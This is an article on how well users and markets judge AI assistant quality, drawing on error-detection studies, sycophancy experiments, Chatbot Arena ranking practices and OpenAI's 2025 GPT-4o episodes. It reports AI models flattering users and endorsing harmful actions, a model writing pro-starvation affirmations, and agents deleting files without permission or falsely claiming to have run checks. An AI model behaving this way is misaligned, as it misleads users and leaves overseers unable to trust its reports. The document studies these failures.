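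Mothers could hardly have achieved this improvement by choosing midwives more carefully. If seven mothers in 1,000 died, a midwife who attended 50 births a year would lose about one mother every three years, through bad luck as well as bad practice. If licensing cut deaths among her patients by 14%, she would lose one fewer mother every 20 years. That 14% is roughly the reduction needed if midwives attended half of all births and accounted for the whole improvement. No family could see the difference, and her neighbours would struggle to see it too. Anderson and colleagues could detect it only by combining records from many places over four decades.

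Early midwifery also came close to the conditions under which Leland's model favours a standard, because quality mattered a great deal and some of it cost little to provide. Infection was a leading cause of death after childbirth, and a midwife could learn to wash her hands and boil her instruments without years of study. A modern rule that adds another year of training for an already competent trade may cost far more and save far fewer lives.

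### How the two kinds of rule compare

| | Disclosure | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers have to do | See the grade, trust it and act on it | Avoid illegal sellers and pay any higher price |
| How sellers evade it | Refuse difficult customers, hide bad grades or benefit from lenient marking | Work illegally, or meet the rule and save on whatever it leaves out |
| Who pays | Low-graded sellers, taxpayers, and customers whom sellers turn away | Customers who face higher prices or lose the service |
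| Where it does better | Common, measurable faults that most buyers want to avoid | Rare, serious faults that buyers cannot see |

The home-services results weaken the case for voluntary certificates, which help only if customers look for them. These customers ignored proof of a licence even when the platform showed it to them. A compulsory licence can still keep out bad electricians even if no customer checks for it.

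Disclosure also works better when customers want the same thing. Almost every diner prefers a clean kitchen, so a single letter grade is useful to nearly all of them. Phillip Leslie pointed out in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurance is different, because some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price. He also expected insurers to adapt to whatever the grade measured, even if it measured the wrong things. People also want different things from an AI assistant, so they would probably learn less from a single overall grade than from separate grades for, say, medical accuracy and coding.

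Public grades and minimum standards both place burdens on the public. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, which added roughly 19% to its food safety budget. But the largest burdens fell on heart patients who got less treatment and poorer families whose child-care centre closed. Researchers miss these harms if they look only at the customers who were still being served.

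Officials can combine public grades with a minimum standard, as Los Angeles did. Its inspectors closed restaurants that repeatedly scored below 60, which protected even diners who ignored the grade cards. Customers chose among the rest, and the cards gave an owner who scored 85 a reason to improve that a minimum of 60 could not provide.

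## Whether people can tell when an AI assistant is wrong

Someone who asks an AI assistant about a headache has only the answer to go on, unless she checks it elsewhere, whereas a Los Angeles diner could read an inspector's grade in the restaurant window. Several experiments have recorded both whether the assistant was right and what its users concluded, to test how well people in her position judge the answers they get.

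### Medical scenarios in a British trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of an illness and asked them to imagine having it. Doctors had written the ten scenarios, which ranged in severity from a cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if they included at least one from a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

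Three groups each used a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

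The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with an AI model, but was better at naming a relevant condition. It did so in a little under half of cases, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people with a model.

The models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, but in conversations with participants they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time. One reason is that people left out some of the necessary information, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely.

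Participants then lost about half of what remained, because they often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking blindly from the models' suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points.

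Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Neither could see the other's conversation, so the first had no particular reason to doubt the advice.

The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 each. People with a real headache would have more reason to be careful and could describe symptoms that weren't in the scenarios, but they might also be frightened.

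### Would newer models change the result?

The trial collected its data between August and October 2024, and its three models are now far behind the best ones. The researchers responded to this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* by citing triage studies of newer models that suggest the same problems remain. Those studies are disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the model had to pick a letter from A to D and could not ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They retested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with messages worded as a patient might write them. But no patients took part, so the retest cannot show how people would interpret the answers.

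Better interviewing seems to recover much of the information that users leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app describe their symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation. Four others drew out more details before giving a final diagnosis, and their diagnoses were on average about 28% more accurate, judged against those that users later reported from their doctors. This comparison doesn't show whether users believed the chatbot's diagnoses or would have noticed if they were wrong.

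Medical training may help people tell when an AI assistant is wrong. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with an AI model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Their training may have helped them recognise a good suggestion, or it may only have helped them describe the case more fully.

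No one seems to have published a repeat of the British trial using the models of late 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registry entry, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, describes a completed trial comparing an AI model with a search engine, but its results do not seem to be public either. Current assistants almost certainly give fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o did. That makes users safer, but it does not by itself make them better at noticing which of two assistants is wrong more often.

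### What makes an answer convincing

Judging an assistant involves two skills: matching one's confidence to how often it is right (calibration) and telling its right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination). Suppose it gets six answers in ten right. A user who thinks each answer is 90% likely to be correct is overconfident by 30 points. A user who gives every answer a 60% chance is well calibrated but cannot tell which four are wrong.

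Users need discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, to avoid acting on a bad answer. Calibration, an accurate sense of how often each assistant is right, could be enough for choosing between assistants. Someone who correctly believes that one assistant is right 60% of the time and another 80% will choose the better one, even if she cannot spot any of their errors.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of language models. The 301 American participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers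 deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this probability predicted whether the answer was right better than participants' estimates did. The models' explanations did not convey this information. When Steyvers and colleagues opened the explanations with wording that matched the probability, expressing doubt when it was low, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. Users can therefore make good use of a model's uncertainty if the company chooses to show it.

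Explanations that only set out the reasoning may not help people tell whether an AI's answer is right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether AI answers to competition maths problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With about 150 judgements of each kind, this gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the working helped.

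Zhu and colleagues then used AI models as judges, which let them test far more answers. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the judges had accepted without seeing any working. For one small model, the judges rejected 71.7% of these errors after reading the working. After that model was trained further on preferred answers, they rejected 60.2%, perhaps because the training made all of its explanations more fluent. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to make errors that were harder to catch. If human readers respond the same way, users of better assistants will encounter fewer mistakes but miss a larger share of them.

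In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know who had written the answers rated low-accuracy AI answers to medical questions about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. They were also willing to act on the low-accuracy answers.

Doctors can also be misled, even when they see an AI system's sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

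When the physician was right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that looked well supported may have come from harder questions. Relying on sources was still sensible in general, since the system was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated it saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Checking sources catches many errors but protects physicians poorly against a wrong answer with a plausible reference.

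### Who checks, and what checking achieves

Users can check an answer against other sources instead of judging it by its appearance. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether they do. Each of 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 also answered each question, and three of its six answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

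Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. People who generally trusted chatbots less checked more. But they were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, so their checking was mostly habit rather than a response to anything suspicious in the answer.

Opening web pages had no clear relationship with getting the question right. Consulting another AI tool was associated with getting it right, but mainly when the original chatbot was right. When the original chatbot was wrong, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions that tend to confuse chatbots, so a second one could easily repeat the mistake.

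Half of the participants had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When its answer was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high as with a neutral chatbot, but there was no clear difference in how many questions they got right.

People may check less in daily life than they do in an experiment. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. Only about a fifth of those 63 had checked what it told them against another source, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. About half had followed the advice, also a lower rate than for those sources, so some may have treated it as a starting point that did not need checking.

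Careful users have found their own ways to check AI answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about legal problems. Some described making ChatGPT and Gemini "argue with each other" to expose mistakes, and in about a fifth of the posts someone brought an AI answer to Reddit for other people to assess. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information in a chatbot's answers. The participants who relied on the chatbot least read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking a response, while those who relied on it most kept going back to its answers.

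A second assistant finds errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and documents, and had AI models review the work. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another company together found 56.7%. Two reviews by the second model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from the second model's ability rather than from combining different models. The mixed pair still missed more than two fifths of the errors. When two assistants disagree, an ordinary user also has to decide which one to believe, and Song's experiment did not include that decision.

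### Does a more reliable assistant get better ratings?

People who cannot spot individual errors might still form an accurate impression of an assistant over a whole conversation. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared such impressions with test results for four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The versions differed only in their instructions:

- Objective: put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and change position only for good reasons.
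- Baseline: no special instructions about personality.
- Soft-sycophantic: support the user and criticise only gently.
- Hard-sycophantic: agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy.

The researchers ran several standard tests on each version. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. In another, the researchers gave it each side's account of the same personal dispute and counted how often it told both people that they were not in the wrong.

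| Version | Right on general knowledge | Right after repeated pressure | Took both sides of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

All four did about equally well on general knowledge, so the instructions did not make the model less informed, but they did change whether it stuck to correct answers.

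Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. The objective version got the worst ratings. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It also scored lower than the baseline on trust (3.73 against 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41).

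Under pressure, the baseline version was right nearly seven times as often as the hard-sycophantic version, but people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly for respect, trust or satisfaction.

These results do not show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. A question about the working week has no correct answer, so participants had little chance to catch the assistant making a mistake. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, which may explain some of the low ratings. But many real users also form their impression of an assistant in conversations where errors are not apparent. In this experiment, such an impression would not have helped them distinguish the baseline from the hard-sycophantic version, and would have steered them away from the most reliable one.

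Participants changed their stated opinion in about 37% of the discussions, with no clear difference between versions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline. Losing confidence can be useful, though it may be unpleasant.

In a separate task, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. They got feedback at least twice from one of the four versions and then revised their drafts. An AI grader, blind to the version used, scored each email from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the baseline, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic version and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality, even though people with the objective version added about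 15 words on average and those with the soft-sycophantic version about 7. Honest criticism may have done little to improve such short complaints, and a harder task might have shown differences between the versions.

### Where errors show

Most of these experiments used questions that users could not easily settle for themselves. Zhu's students, who had passed a maths test and could work through the problems, did much better. People can also judge an assistant well when they later see whether its answer was right. The table roughly ranks common tasks by how soon and how surely an error shows, with the soonest and surest at the top. The ranking is a judgement based on how each task works, not a measurement.

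| Task | What reveals an error | How soon | How surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or a formula that does not run | An error message | Seconds | Always |
| Accounts that should balance | The total differs from the bank statement | Minutes | Usually, unless two errors cancel out |
| A booking or an order | No confirmation, or the wrong thing arrives | Minutes to weeks | Nearly always |
| A fact that is easy to look up | Another source contradicts it | Minutes | Only if the user looks |
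| Code that runs but miscalculates | A failed test or an odd result | Days to months | Sometimes |
| A summary of a long document | The original | When someone reads it | Rarely |
| A clause in a contract | A dispute | Months to years | Only if there is a dispute |
| Advice about symptoms | The illness gets worse | Days to years | Rarely, as many symptoms clear up anyway |
| Advice about a pension | A lower income in retirement | Decades | Hardly ever, as luck also plays a part |

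How easily people can tell that an AI assistant is wrong can depend on their skill. A programmer who writes good tests may find a miscalculation in an assistant's code within minutes, while someone who has never written code may not find it at all.

Even near the top of the table, users see only some of an assistant's faults. A traveller knows whether the hotel has her booking, but not whether the assistant overlooked a better room at a lower price.

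Choice disciplines quality only if people both notice errors and can tell which assistant makes more of them. Suppose one assistant gets 5% of answers wrong and another 10%. A user who noticed every error would need about 430 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If she noticed only one error in ten, she would need about 4,700 from each. Collecting those answers would take her more than two and a half years at ten questions a day, split evenly between the two assistants, and by then the companies would probably have replaced both models.

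## Which AI answers people prefer

Users can usually tell whether an assistant agrees with them, even when they cannot tell whether it is right. An honest assistant gains customers if users prefer one that disagrees when it has good reason to, but may lose them if users prefer agreement. Researchers have tested this preference by giving people more and less agreeable assistants and asking which they would use again. A public website has also collected millions of votes from people choosing between two anonymous answers.

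### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The score is the share of endorsements among answers that either endorsed or criticised the action.

On ordinary requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models endorsed it 48% more often, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. On statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average.

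That 47% leaves out the majority of answers, which took no clear position. A typical model clearly endorsed or criticised only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it openly endorsed about one in ten of the full set. Cheng and colleagues also tried other ways of counting, including one that treated implicit approval as endorsement, and the models still endorsed users much more often than humans did.

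Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Random guessing would have done so in 50%, so the result could reflect either flattery or poor judgement. Naveed and Fain's two-sided test avoids this problem.

### Advice about personal conflicts

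Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

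The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the agreeing reply than after the disagreeing one. Every scale has a maximum of 7.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
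| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those whose AI had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had agreed.

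A warm, chatty style did not change these judgements, so making an assistant sound more neutral would probably not help. Participants trusted replies more when they believed a person had written them, but replies they believed came from an AI influenced their judgements just as much.

Some participants called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair". The preprint reports that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them. Some of those who preferred agreement may therefore have mistaken it for impartiality. If so, they failed to notice the difference between the assistants and did not knowingly choose flattery.

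These experiments do not show that people reject honesty. The disagreeing chatbot in the third experiment condemned everyone, including anyone who had behaved well, so it was no more honest than the agreeing one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between agreeing and disagreeing replies.

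### A choice of three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, offered 500 Americans a choice of three assistants, labelled only A, B and C. Participants described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each assistant. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone.

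Participants then picked the assistant they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a clear difference.

People who picked the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging assistant to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

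Many of these people therefore seem to have known they were choosing companionship rather than better advice. But 45.4% picked one of the other two assistants, which would be a large market for a company that offered less flattery. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so participants had little time to find out whether the advice was good.

Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the preference faded over three weeks. They assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a group without one, and asked those with an assistant to have 12 conversations about personal matters. Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently found it more helpful than users of the neutral one found theirs. They also felt better understood, and this feeling grew over time.

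At the same time, they became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. People were about equally likely to drop out whichever assistant they had, but this is weak evidence about whether real customers would leave, because participants earned a bonus for finishing.

What people say they want from an assistant may also be a poor guide to what they choose. In a separate survey, respondents said emotional support and reassurance mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI, while practical advice mattered about equally from both.

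### Thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got very different results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much tax someone owed, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Many of the decisions affected their pay.

Each participant first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving the stranger a lot or a little. For about a third of their decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For the rest, they talked for about three minutes to either an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one before choosing. The more sycophantic assistant had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

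Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's first leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 decisions. To test whether this pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, the researchers compared the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

| Before the final choice | Arguments supporting the first leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices |
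|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 s.d. |
| Ordinary assistant | 62% | 0.81 s.d. |
| More sycophantic assistant | 77% | 1.00 s.d. |

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, while the more sycophantic one left it about the same as with no chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect of a sycophantic assistant in these tasks, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learned from the opposing arguments the assistant did raise, because they were most likely to have overlooked these. When a decision had a correct answer, talking to the ordinary assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic assistant seemed to reduce errors by less, though it made people more certain of their choices.

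A narrower gap is not always an improvement, because someone's first leaning may have been right. The estimate also depends partly on three yes-or-no decisions. When the researchers instead used people's confidence in each option, the gap narrowed by 0.13 s.d.

After each chat, participants rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same one again. They did not know which version or model they had used. For 1% of participants, one of these answers determined which assistant they got later, which gave everyone a reason to answer truthfully. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, so the experiment can compare the effect of more flattery with the effect of a newer model.

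| Effect on | More sycophantic instructions | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share wanting the same assistant again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. A smaller share wanted to use it again, but that difference could be due to chance. The newer model's advantage was larger, which suggests that users can favour a better model without knowing its name. But participants may have liked its fluency rather than its accuracy.

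Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about two thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant. Sycophancy has shown no clear upward trend since 2024. In the experiment, one extra sentence of instructions made the assistant more sycophantic. Companies could easily have done the same to their models, but they do not appear to be doing so.

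### Why the studies can all be right

The three groups of researchers compared different assistants.

| Study | Topic | More agreeable assistant | Alternative | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Says the user was right | Says the user was wrong | Higher ratings for the agreeable one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Affirms the user's views | Neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose the agreeable one |
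| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Builds the user's confidence | Ordinary, but already sycophantic | Slightly lower ratings for the agreeable one |

The agreeing chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. People therefore preferred a typical amount of agreement to condemnation, and in the economic decisions they slightly preferred it to a higher amount. Both results make sense if people want some agreement but not too much. Naveed and Fain's ratings of four versions of one model also fit this pattern.

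Whether sycophancy appears to distort decisions also depends on the comparison. In the economic experiment, the gap between the two groups was 0.18 s.d. wider with the more sycophantic assistant than with the ordinary one. Comparing only those two assistants would suggest that sycophancy pushes people apart, but the gap was no wider with either assistant than among people who had no chat. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group without a chat, so their agreeing chatbot may have made people less willing to apologise, or their disagreeing one may have made people more willing.

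The topic probably matters as well. Someone who listens to flattery about how to divide a budget can lose money, but a comforting answer about whether she treated her sister badly may not harm her until much later, and her opinion of herself is at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on such personal questions. Their participants were keener to consult an assistant about decisions with a correct answer than about moral ones.

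This suggests that adding more and more flattery is a poor way for companies to win customers, and so is removing it all, at least for personal advice. The effect of reducing flattery is less clear for practical questions, because the economic experiment did not include an assistant less sycophantic than the ordinary one.

### Blind votes between anonymous models

On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, visitors type any request they like, get answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. As Contrary Research explains, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and ignores any votes cast after that. A company's reputation therefore cannot sway the voter, but voters usually judge the answer before they can find out whether it was correct.

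The site turns votes into ratings with the formula that companies use to fit reward models, rescaled to resemble chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Here *R* is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the model's answer about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%. The formula accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, which a simple count of wins would not. It can also rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them.

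Voters tend to favour longer answers, which also impressed Steyvers and colleagues' participants, and answers with more headings, lists and bold type. To correct for this, the site's organisers added measures of style to the formula:

ln(odds that A wins) = difference in quality + *b* × difference in length + similar terms for formatting

Suppose two models win equally often when their answers are the same length, but one usually writes more and wins 60% of the time when it does. Without the correction, that model would rate about 70 points higher in those contests. With the correction, the formula attributes the extra wins to length and rates the models as equal.

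Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site found that style affected votes on web-search answers differently than votes on other answers, so it went back to uncorrected ratings for that leaderboard while it investigated. In May 2026 it used the same method to correct for two other biases in votes from ongoing chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies.

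These corrections cannot remove the effect of every feature that wins votes but doesn't improve an answer. Words and bullet points are easy to count, but it is harder to measure whether an answer tells the voter what she wants to hear. The corrections may also penalise longer answers whose extra length comes from useful information.

### How companies could pick a winner

In early 2025 some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they chose. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

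Choosing the best score from many versions of a model raises its rating even if the versions are equally good, because some get lucky votes. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

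Choosing the best-scoring version raises a score more when the versions really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them, although the two versions' margins of error overlapped. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found bigger gains but reported them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

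Private testing also lets a company find out what voters like and release that. A lead gained this way remains as more people vote, while one that comes from luck disappears. In April 2025 the site's organisers said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added a separate entry for the version Meta had released for download.

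Companies can also train on the questions that voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling Arena's questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

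### What the site measures now

The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. It has raised $150 million from investors. Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, the site has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should reduce the advantage of a lucky score, but the label does not show how many other versions the developer tried.

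Arena also began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in November 2025 it added separate rankings for expert-level questions and for fields such as medicine and law. Arena's Max service uses more than five million votes to choose a model for each request, so votes can now affect which model people use even if they never look at the rankings.

The biggest change is that some rankings no longer depend only on which answer people prefer. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, follows models through longer tasks and records signs of success or failure, such as whether the user downloads the result or asks for another attempt. These measures can also create odd incentives. One originally gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after the user complained, but none for getting the work right the first time, until Arena changed it in September 2026.

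In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 work sessions. It measures failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have run checks. Newer models generally did better, but even the leading ones still failed in these ways. A voter who sees only a confident final answer would probably miss a false claim about checking, so such an index can reveal differences in honesty that don't show up in blind votes.

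## How AI companies and their customers have behaved

The third condition, that sellers gain by improving or lose customers by not improving, can only be tested in the real market, where customers stay, complain or leave. In an experiment, a participant's preference for a flattering answer doesn't affect any company's sales. OpenAI's model GPT-4o led to two disputes with customers. Users objected first when an update made the model flatter them too much, and again when the company withdrew the model, which they found warm.

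### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Complaints soon followed. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback took about a day.

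OpenAI explained the failure twice. It first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that score the model's answers in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

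An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The candid answer wins if only the main signal counts, but the flattering one wins once users' ratings carry more than a third of the weight in the total score.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because the users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the experts.

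The trial users and the people who complained may have had the same tastes, since someone may enjoy one flattering answer but tire of flattery after a weekend. But the preference for a sycophantic assistant did not fade in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, so the strength of the flattery probably mattered too.

Complaints alone seem to have made OpenAI act, since neither of its accounts of the episode mentions lost customers. But people could easily see the flattery. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. If the change had been subtle, the same user trials might have favoured it and few people would have complained.

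OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials looked good. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it has kept the second promise. The best independent evidence on sycophancy is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of no clear upward trend since 2024.

### The protest over GPT-4o's retirement

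In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users found the new model colder and less creative. After protests, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users within 24 hours, according to *AI model shutdowns prompt emotional responses and user protests*. OpenAI later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

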